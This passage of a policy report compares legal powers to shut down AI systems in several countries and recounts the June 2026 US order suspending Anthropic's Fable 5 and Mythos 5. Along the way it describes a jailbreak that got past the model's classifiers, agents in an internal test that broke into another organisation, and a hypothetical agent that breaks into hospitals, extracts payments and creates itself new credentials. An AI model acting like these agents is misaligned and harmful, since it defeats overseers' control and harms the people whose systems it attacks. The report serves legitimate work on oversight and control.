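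The bill places no geographical limit on an order. A company that "shuts down" its technology would ordinarily do so everywhere, and the definition of a covered entity doesn't depend on nationality, so a foreign developer with enough revenue could qualify. But American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The bill authorises investigations outside the country, "consistent with applicable law", but has no similar wording for shutdown orders. A company might therefore argue that it can keep serving European users from machines in Frankfurt. The government's best reply would be that the order governs the conduct of a company in the United States, whose staff there control the service. The government probably has the stronger argument against an American developer, but a weaker one against a foreign developer with no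 American staff or machines.

### Other American proposals

The other kill-switch bills of September 2026 leave the shutdown decision to the companies. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, said his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy said that the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it. A foreign developer would have to build a switch to sell to American customers, but the bill would not let any official force it to use the switch.

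*Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), an account of the bills in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság, identifies a problem with each approach. Letting officials hold the switch gives the state a very serious power over private companies' systems, while letting developers hold it leaves the final safeguard with firms competing to build ever more capable models. In the July incident, OpenAI took eight days to discover what its own agents were doing, which seems to favour giving officials at least a backup power. But officials who learn of an emergency from the company would act no faster, and the victim was the first to cut off the agents' credentials.

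On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that an open-ended requirement could extend to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected this as another cause of delay. H.R. 9917's thresholds largely address Paul's concern, since few prescription tools cost $100 million in computing power to develop. But a hospital's tool may depend on a model that cost that much, and an order against the model would disable the tool.

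In the House, Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. ITPro treats it as separate from Kennedy's bill of the same name. Kean said it was essential for humans to remain in control of complex AI systems, but he did not say in that statement who could trigger a shutdown under his bill.

The Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four other cosponsors, goes further than any of the kill-switch bills in one respect, because it covers AI development. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development work if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. The secretary could therefore act before an incident and stop work on a model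 that no customer had ever used, which would fill two of the main gaps in H.R. 9917. Its trigger is vaguer, however, since an official must judge what is imminent and catastrophic without a death toll or a sabotaged shutdown as evidence.

None of these bills had good prospects in the autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected no movement on any of the three AI bills then before them. President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN, and the House was about to leave until after the November elections. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce a new one.

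The US government can interrupt access to a model under existing law. Export controls temporarily blocked Anthropic's models earlier in 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order telling state agencies to study how to encourage or require developers to build emergency stops. If California required these stops, the requirement would reach unusually far for a state law, because several leading developers have their headquarters there.

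### The United Kingdom

A British proposal for a kill switch is aimed at data centres instead. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Computer Weekly, the trigger would be a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. The minister could therefore act before an incident, while H.R. 9917 would require the American secretary to wait for one.

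Data-centre operators would have to install the technical equipment needed to carry out an order and regularly rehearse using it. After a shutdown, they could reopen only once they had taken mitigation measures and begun monitoring for further incidents. The minister would have to give as much notice as possible so that operators could challenge the decision in the High Court. This protects operators better than the American procedure, in which a company must obey an order before challenging it, but only if the emergency leaves time for notice.

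An operator often cannot see which model a tenant is running, particularly if the tenant encrypts its work. An order to stop one AI system might therefore mean stopping everything that tenant runs, or a whole hall of machines. The usefulness of the required equipment would depend on how well it could isolate one tenant from the rest.

The underlying Bill already covers some foreign companies. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that the Bill's ordinary security duties apply to data centres with at least one megawatt of rated power for computing equipment, or ten megawatts if a business runs the centre only for itself. These duties apply wherever the operator is established, as long as it provides the service in the United Kingdom. A shutdown power with the same thresholds would miss many places where a trained model could run. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly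 10 kilowatts, so a site just below one megawatt could hold almost a hundred such servers.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, took up the idea in the House of Lords in September. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that he called the power a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. Mondaq quotes it as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", and it argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop them elsewhere.

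The government's argument holds for a model served from many countries. If British data centres handle 3 per cent of a model's requests, closing them stops at most 3 per cent of the activity, and a British user could probably reach the same model on a machine in Ireland. But the argument does not address an attack launched from British machines. Andrea Miotti of Control AI argued in support of the Commons amendment that the country is not truly sovereign over AI "if it can't pull the plug" on threats arising on its own soil. If an attacker has rented a British cluster to break into hospitals, closing it could stop most or all of that attack, at least until the attacker found other machines. The power would therefore be a poor tool against a global model, but Britain could still have a use for it against attacks run from its own data centres.

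Ministers could fill the gap with a broad power they already have under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets them make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in war or terrorism, national security. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and allow property to be requisitioned, so a government could conceivably use them to stop the machines in a British data centre. They expire after 30 days at most, and Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them. But ministers would have to show that existing legislation was too slow or might not be effective enough, and they did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The powers are probably too unfamiliar to rely on when an AI attack is spreading by the hour.

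In an amendment tabled on 19 October, the government proposed its own power to find out how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent them from recurring (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Consultation with industry and secondary legislation would follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause, tabled at about the same time, that would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world and give ministers very broad discretion to inspect them and test their systems.

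It is unclear whether this clause would let the government order a shutdown. Inspection and testing are powers to gather information, but a duty to prevent recurrence might require a developer to suspend a model until it had fixed a fault, and the later regulations could supply the detail. As the government has presented it, the clause has much less force than the data-centre amendment but a much wider geographical scope, which would let Britain demand answers from a developer in San Francisco.

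Peers were also trying to strengthen the bodies that would carry out such work. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports amendments from Lord Tarassenko that would give statutory powers to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, and one from Lord Birt for a single cyber regulator. The government opposed the single regulator but proposed 64 amendments of its own to the Bill, which was still before Parliament that autumn.

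### The European Union

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may also require the provider to comply with the Act's obligations or to reduce a serious risk. The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

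For a company with annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. The maximum American fine would reach that amount after 75 days.

The trigger is much looser than in H.R. 9917. The Commission can act where a measure is "necessary and appropriate", even if there has been no incident, death or sabotage. It can order that a risk be mitigated only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, which the Act defines to include reasonably foreseeable harms as well as actual ones. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts may lead to such an evaluation. The Act sets no such requirement for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

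The Act also covers a wider range of models than H.R. 9917. It presumes that a model has systemic capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but Article 93 also covers ordinary general-purpose models below that level. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested 10^23 operations as an indicative threshold for general-purpose models. At the rental price assumed above, H.R. 9917's threshold is several hundred times higher. The Act has no revenue condition and covers open-weight models, though recalling files that thousands of people have downloaded would be largely symbolic.

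The procedure was built for product regulation. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and can make any resulting commitments binding. A provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before an adverse decision. The Commission can skip this period in urgent cases, but the Act has no emergency procedure like the American bill's, in which the order comes first and a petition follows within 48 hours. A weekend-long attack would probably be over before the Commission completed its first formal step.

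The order goes to the provider, usually the developer, wherever it is established. The EU bases its authority over foreign providers on their access to its market. A non-EU provider must also appoint a representative in the Union, whom the Commission can contact. But a withdrawal covers only the European market, so a developer could comply by refusing European customers while still serving the rest of the world, perhaps even from machines in Dublin. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A model in internal testing, like the one in July, would therefore be mostly outside this power, just as it is outside H.R. 9917. Closing the building where such a model runs would be up to the member state where the building is located.

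### China

China relies on general powers over networks and emergencies, which its officials can apply to AI without first deciding what counts as a dangerous model. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, as enacted in 2016, allows temporary measures, such as restricting network communications in a particular area, when they are needed to protect national security and public order or to deal with a major security incident. The State Council, China's cabinet, must decide on or approve these measures. Other provisions let provincial and higher authorities require network operators to remove dangers and stop an incident from spreading. Network operators include anyone who owns or administers a network, as well as companies that provide services over one, so data centres, cloud companies and AI developers can all receive such orders.

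The legislature amended the law in 2025, with effect from January 2026, and added an article on AI. The article provides for research support and stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, but not for a specific shutdown power. The government hardly needs one, because under the Emergency Response Law, authorities handling a public-security incident can also take control of buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a specified area.

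China has more precise rules for public chatbots and similar products. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, allow regulators to order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, though the broader cybersecurity and emergency laws would still cover them.

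China's legal claims beyond its borders are mostly defensive. If a foreign generative AI service offered in China breaks Chinese rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked at the network level. This cuts off users in China but leaves the service running everywhere else. China can also impose sanctions, such as freezing property, on foreigners whose activities endanger its cybersecurity. Neither measure stops a machine in another country. Beijing could pressure Chinese companies over the few data centres they run abroad, but these powers are written mainly for networks inside mainland China.

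### Australia

Of the laws in force, Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 comes closest to an emergency power over the machines themselves. It covers assets including *critical data storage or processing assets*. These are broadly facilities that a commercial provider uses wholly or mainly to serve governments or to handle business-critical data for other critical infrastructure. Many large cloud data centres are likely to qualify, but a cluster used only to train one company's models might not.

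In Australia, the responsible minister can authorise the head of the department to issue an *action direction*, an order requiring a company to do, or stop doing, a specified thing. The minister can do this only if an incident has occurred, is occurring or is imminent, and has affected or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset. There must also be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and no other regulatory system that could deal with it in practice. Finally, the minister must be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and that the direction is proportionate and technically feasible.

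The minister can also authorise directions about assets other than the one under attack, if they are in the sectors the Act covers. For example, if an AI system were attacking a power company from a data centre, a direction could go to the data centre. Refusing to comply is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

If a direction would not work in a cyber incident, the government can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber-intelligence agency, to intervene. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree. The agency's staff can then enter the company's systems, change or delete data, disconnect computers from a network and remove them from the premises. Neither H.R. 9917 nor the EU's Article 93 allows anything similar. The Australian power means the government does not have to rely on the company's cooperation, which DW criticised the American bill for doing,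 but government technicians would still need to find the right machines in a data centre they had never worked in.

The Act can be used only when an incident affects critical infrastructure. A rogue agent's unauthorised access to an electricity company's computers would easily meet this requirement. It would be much harder to apply the Act to a system that was giving accurate instructions for making a pathogen but had not yet affected any infrastructure. The assets must also be in Australia. The Act applies to conduct outside the country, which helps if the manager of an Australian data centre works in Singapore, but it does not cover data centres located there.

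The following table compares the main powers.

| Power and status | Who decides | Trigger | Addressee | What it covers | Claim abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Large companies operating and offering a model | Systems costing over $100 million in compute | No geographical limit, but open to challenge |
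| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (bill) | The company | The company's own judgement | Sellers of advanced models | Models sold in the US | Foreign sellers must build a switch |
| US Frontier Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | AI developers | AI development | Unclear |
| UK data-centre amendment (rejected by government) | Secretary of State | Catastrophic risk | Data-centre operators | UK data centres and AI systems in them | None over machines abroad |
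| UK October clause (proposed) | Ministers | AI cyber incidents | AI companies | Inspection and testing; no established power to stop | Companies anywhere |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Measure is necessary and appropriate | Model provider | General-purpose models on the EU market | Foreign providers, for the EU market only |
| China's Cybersecurity Law (in force) | State Council, other authorities | Major security incident or threat to public order | Network operators | Networks in mainland China | Blocking of foreign services; sanctions |
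| Australia's critical infrastructure law (in force) | Minister; prime minister and defence minister also for intervention | Serious incident affecting critical infrastructure | Companies responsible for the assets | Assets in Australia, including major data centres | Conduct abroad relating to those assets |

### When two governments give contrary orders

If the United States orders an American cloud company to stop a model everywhere, and Ireland orders the company to keep the model running in its Dublin data centre because hospitals depend on it, the company can't obey both orders.

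The American Law Institute's 1987 *Restatement* of foreign relations law sets out the traditional rule that a state generally may not require a person to do something in another state that the other state's law prohibits. Ireland would therefore have the better claim in Dublin. But applying the rule requires agreement on where the act takes place. An engineer in Seattle can stop the Dublin machines through the control plane, and the US government could say that it had regulated only what the engineer did in Seattle.

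The clearest precedent is a 1982 dispute between the United States and its allies over a Soviet gas pipeline. In June, the Reagan administration tried to obstruct the pipeline by extending its export controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Dresser France, a French subsidiary of a Texas company, had a contract to supply compressors for the pipeline. The French government, which could enforce its orders at the company's factory, ordered the company to deliver them, and it did. The United States then cut the subsidiary off from American exports. Britain also forbade several companies to comply with the American rules. The host states prevailed that November, when the United States withdrew the controls, although no court had resolved the dispute.

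Britain has used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, a *blocking statute*, meaning a law that forbids companies to comply with certain foreign measures. Under the Act, a minister can prohibit anyone carrying on business in the United Kingdom from complying with a foreign rule on international trade that threatens British trading interests. A minister could try to use it against a foreign shutdown order, but a company might argue that an order issued for public safety does not regulate trade.

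The EU's 1996 blocking statute is narrower. It forbids European companies from complying with American laws listed in an annex, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It would cover the Kill Switch Act only if the Commission added the Act to the annex. The European Parliament and member states would then have time to object, so the process is far too slow for an emergency.

A case about telephone lines shows how the EU statute works when it applies. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the statute's ban on complying with the sanctions applied even though no American authority had ordered the termination. The company could still end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggested it was following the American sanctions, it had to prove otherwise.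 A German court also had to consider whether annulling the termination would cause Telekom disproportionate losses, which mattered because its parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

China has broader powers. Its Commerce Ministry adopted rules in 2021 that allow it to prohibit compliance with foreign measures it considers unjustified, and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of the same year forbids organisations from helping to carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese citizens and companies. An American order that singled out Chinese customers could easily fall under these laws, though an order that stopped a malfunctioning model for everybody would be harder to call discriminatory.

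Blocking statutes give a company a legal reason to resist a foreign order, but seldom a strong financial reason. Germany punishes a breach of the EU statute with a fine of up to €500,000, while H.R. 9917 would allow fines of up to $20 million for each day a company disobeys an order. American courts also do not automatically excuse a company from complying because of a blocking statute. In 1987 the Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* that a French blocking statute did not take away an American court's power to order French companies to produce evidence. The Cloud Act lets a provider ask a court to cancel a demand for data if complying would break the law of certain partner countries, but H.R. 9917 has no equivalent for shutdown orders.

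When governments disagree about a shutdown, the physical facts matter more than the statutes, and they give the advantage to whichever government wants the machines off. Ireland can order the Dublin machines off and have their power cut, even if Washington wants them on. If Washington orders them off and Ireland objects, the company's American engineers can stop them remotely. To keep them running, Ireland would need local staff, working credentials and a control plane that did not depend on the American headquarters. France could compel delivery of compressors that already existed in a French factory, but a cloud service needs continual authorisation, updates and maintenance. An order to keep a service running is therefore likely to fail unless the host state has prepared for it.

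Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, complained that Britain's public risk register says too little about foreign states using legal powers such as sanctions to cut off critical digital services, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT*. Twenty MPs supported her amendment requiring a "digital sovereignty strategy" to reduce dependence on foreign services. Mark Boost of the British cloud company Civo similarly told ITPro that reliance on foreign suppliers gives foreign powers an effective kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest in reducing that reliance, but he is largely right about the law. Even if a British minister forbade an American operator to obey a US shutdown order, the minister might have no way to restart machines the operator had switched off.

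## Shutdown by order to the model developer

When a developer keeps a model's weights private and is the only one serving the model, an order to the developer is the most direct way to stop the model worldwide, because nobody has to find the machines or ask the host country. Each request includes the model's name. If engineers remove that name from the service's list of accepted models, new requests for it fail everywhere, whether they would have been handled in Virginia or Sweden.

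The only full-scale case was in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off for everyone within about five hours.

### From the warning to the shutdown

Anthropic released the models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for the general public, has stronger safeguards. These include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful work, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

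Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past some of the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials. On Friday 12 June the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified threat to national security. The models were still running when the deadline passed.

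The formal order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic had no such licence, so the requirement was in effect an immediate ban. It applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

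As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic chose one because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. An internet address gives a user's rough location and a bank card shows where it was issued, but neither reveals citizenship. Blocking foreign addresses would have left foreigners in California with access. Business customers' software also sends requests on behalf of employees whom Anthropic never sees. The company risked prosecution if it let one foreigner in and faced no comparable penalty for shutting Americans out, so shutting down for everyone was the safest way to comply.

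Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 12:50 am on 13 June, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). That time is probably in UTC, which would make it 8:50 pm on 12 June in Washington, three and a half hours after the letter. Axios reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. On Axios' timeline, the 90-minute deadline had expired nearly three hours before the letter came, although Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) treats the 90 minutes as the time allowed for obeying the letter. Anthropic had resisted the phone call but obeyed the written order, which suggests that a formal legal power made a difference.

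Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, its most capable general model before Fable 5.

### Copies in other companies' clouds

Fable 5 was also sold through several cloud companies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it through two services (AWS, 2026). Anthropic operated Claude Platform on AWS and could close access there itself, but it had to ask AWS to close access on Amazon Bedrock, which AWS operated.

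AWS revoked access to the models almost at once. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the notice, posted at 9:26 pm Washington time, in which AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions. If the time zone is right, AWS posted this 36 minutes after Anthropic's own notice. AWS had launched Fable 5 on Bedrock in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, so a letter from Washington to a company in San Francisco stopped the model on machines in Sweden without the Swedish government's involvement.

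GitHub (2026), Microsoft's software-hosting company, suspended Fable 5 the same day in all versions of its coding assistant, Copilot. In late June Anthropic promised to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so the shutdown had covered all three. Anthropic did not say when access had stopped on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products also had to adjust. By 11:04 pm Notion, which makes workplace software, had disabled the model and switched its customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). Netlify, a web-hosting company, reported early the next morning that requests to Fable 5 through its gateway were failing.

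The cloud providers' cooperation was probably easier to get than it would be in other cases, because AWS is an American company and Amazon had raised the alarm. A foreign cloud operator running its own copy of the models might have waited for an order from its own government. Even in June, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised customers to check whether any provider was still sending their requests to the suspended models.

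### The legal basis

Lutnick's order took the form of an *is-informed letter*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, uses such letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The procedure is very quick. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The government also did not have to show that anything had gone wrong, which the AI Kill Switch Act would require.

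Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

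Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing such a diversion. But the regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered citizens of every foreign country, including close allies. The firm could find no precedent for that.

More fundamentally, it is unclear whether answering a question counts as an export at all. Someone who uses a hosted model receives text and never sees the weights or source code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over such access, which implies that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

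The government might reply that a user can extract much of a model's ability by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers (*distillation*). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet under the export rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export. If laborious extraction does not matter for a program, it is hard to see why it should matter for a model. The essay notes that handing over the weights probably would be an export, so export law gives the government more control over the weights than over the service.

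Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. A week later the Commerce Department withdrew the order, which removed much of the reason for a court to decide whether it was lawful. The order's legal weakness had no visible effect on its reach. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the evening it arrived, whereas a lawsuit takes at least days. A legally doubtful order can therefore stop a model worldwide for as long as the developer would rather obey than risk the penalties.

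### The government's grounds and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restriction was necessary. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models and use them for cyberattacks. An official told Axios' *Scoop* that Amazon's finding had alarmed the administration and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Another person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for treating the bypass as an isolated problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

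Anthropic replied that the bypass, or *jailbreak*, was narrow. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and argued that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing anything new. It still supported a right for the government to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

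Later tests supported Anthropic on the narrow point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. These are a company's tests of its own product, but other researchers could repeat them. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris of the security company Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

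The government had a better argument about future risk. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. The company had also conceded that somebody would probably find a *universal jailbreak* eventually, a technique that unlocks a wide range of the blocked abilities. A cautious official could take a small breach as a warning of a larger one. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising its product as something close to a weapon. But all this was already known on 9 June, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had heard about the release several times in advance and had not objected.

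The shutdown stopped nearly all use of the two models. But if Anthropic's tests are right, it probably did almost nothing to stop the behaviour in Amazon's report, because anyone could get the same results that evening from Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model.

### Who lost access

The order targeted foreigners but also cut off every American user. Greenberg Traurig noted that companies could lose service even where access by their American staff would have raised no export problem. Mythos 5's users were organisations looking for weaknesses before attackers found them, so the order affected some of the defenders the government wanted to protect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

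Foreign governments, including Britain's, lost access to the models without having any say in the decision. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's AI Security Institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*).

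The European Commission reacted mildly in public. A spokesperson said that it was assessing the practical consequences and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. By 25 June EU officials had discussed access with the White House, because Anthropic could not restore it without the US government's permission. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission take a model off the European market but does not let it keep one there.

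Politicians from France and the Netherlands responded by calling for European AI that Washington could not switch off (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the order as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another, because a commercial contract gives no protection when the supplier's own government intervenes. Such a guarantee might have helped in June, when the danger was disputed and nobody was under attack, but it would be less dependable in a worse emergency, when the government that gave it would have the strongest reason to break it.

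### How the order ended

The Commerce Department first relaxed the order on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that they numbered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic now had to check only which organisation a user belonged to, which avoided the problem that had caused the general shutdown. Fable 5, which had hundreds of millions of potential users, remained off.

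On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic announced the decision that day. Lutnick confirmed it on X, writing that the government had worked with the company for two weeks to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, more than 18 days after the shutdown. Access through outside cloud providers was to follow as quickly as possible.

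Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but the classifier also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents the withdrawal of the controls as a result of these commitments.

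The order probably influenced other developers too. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing and avoided a licensing system, but one person familiar with the events told Axios that the letter had created a licensing regime in practice. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer, at the government's request, released its new models only to a small group of trusted partners. That developer had received no public order, so the threat of one may have been enough to make it limit the release.

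### Where a developer's control ends

A developer can quickly shut down only the copies of its model that it runs itself or that a cooperative partner runs for it. Its control weakens as other parties take over the machines.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Likely effect of an order to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service, on owned or rented machines | The developer | The model stops in every country |
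| A service run by a cloud operator, such as Bedrock | The cloud operator | The model stops if the operator acts on the developer's request |
| A licensed copy on a customer's own servers | The customer | The result depends on the contract and on any licence check in the software |
| A stolen or published copy | Whoever runs it | None |

The same model can appear in more than one row. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which announces a later version, distinguishes between models on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages and those that Google manages. To stop every copy, a government would therefore need to know about each arrangement and might also have to send orders to the cloud companies.

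A licensed copy is harder to stop because the customer holds the files. The developer can cancel the licence, withhold updates and sue, but none of this stops a running machine. Some software must contact its maker's server at regular intervals and stops working if authorisation is denied. A developer could use such a check to shut down a model remotely, but only if the machine has an outside connection. Banks, armed forces and other cautious customers sometimes keep sensitive systems on isolated networks, where the check would be impossible. A determined customer could also remove the check from the software. Officials would then have to send the order to the customer, as in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case of the cyber firm.

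The June order was also an easy test in other ways. Anthropic complied and kept the model's weights closed, and the model was not trying to stay in operation. The order was meant to keep certain people from using a system that was working normally. Refusing their requests fully achieves this, even though the weights remain in storage and the company can still run the model internally. The letter did not bar Anthropic's American employees from running it.

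A runaway system, by contrast, might not depend on customers' requests. Closing OpenAI's public service, for example, would not have affected the agents in the July break-in, which were running in an internal test. An order can require the developer to stop such a test, but the developer can comply only if it knows which processes to stop and still controls the machines they run on.

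## Shutdown at the data centre, the network connection and the power supply

If a developer cannot or will not stop a model, a government can try to stop the machines running it. Officials first have to find those machines. They can then order the data-centre operator to switch them off, network carriers to disconnect them, or an electricity utility to cut their power.

In their white paper, Colgan and colleagues test this route with the hypothetical case of a mid-sized firm's agent running on leased capacity in a colocation centre. The agent has broken into hospitals, utilities and other organisations and is extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It has also used the firm's verified billing relationship to create more credentials, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. The case deliberately involves a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify.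 Officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency, but here they would probably have to follow the law.

The paper's main finding is that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the agent's power quickly enough. It describes five failure modes, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. The paper covers only US domestic authority, and some of these problems would be smaller in other countries.

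The table shows what each kind of physical shutdown involves. The times are rough estimates for cases where the order is valid and the company cooperates.

| What officials stop | What they must know | Who acts | Time | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant's racks | The building, the racks and the tenant | Data-centre operator | Minutes to hours | Other customers of that tenant |
| A whole building | The building | Data-centre operator | Minutes | Every tenant |
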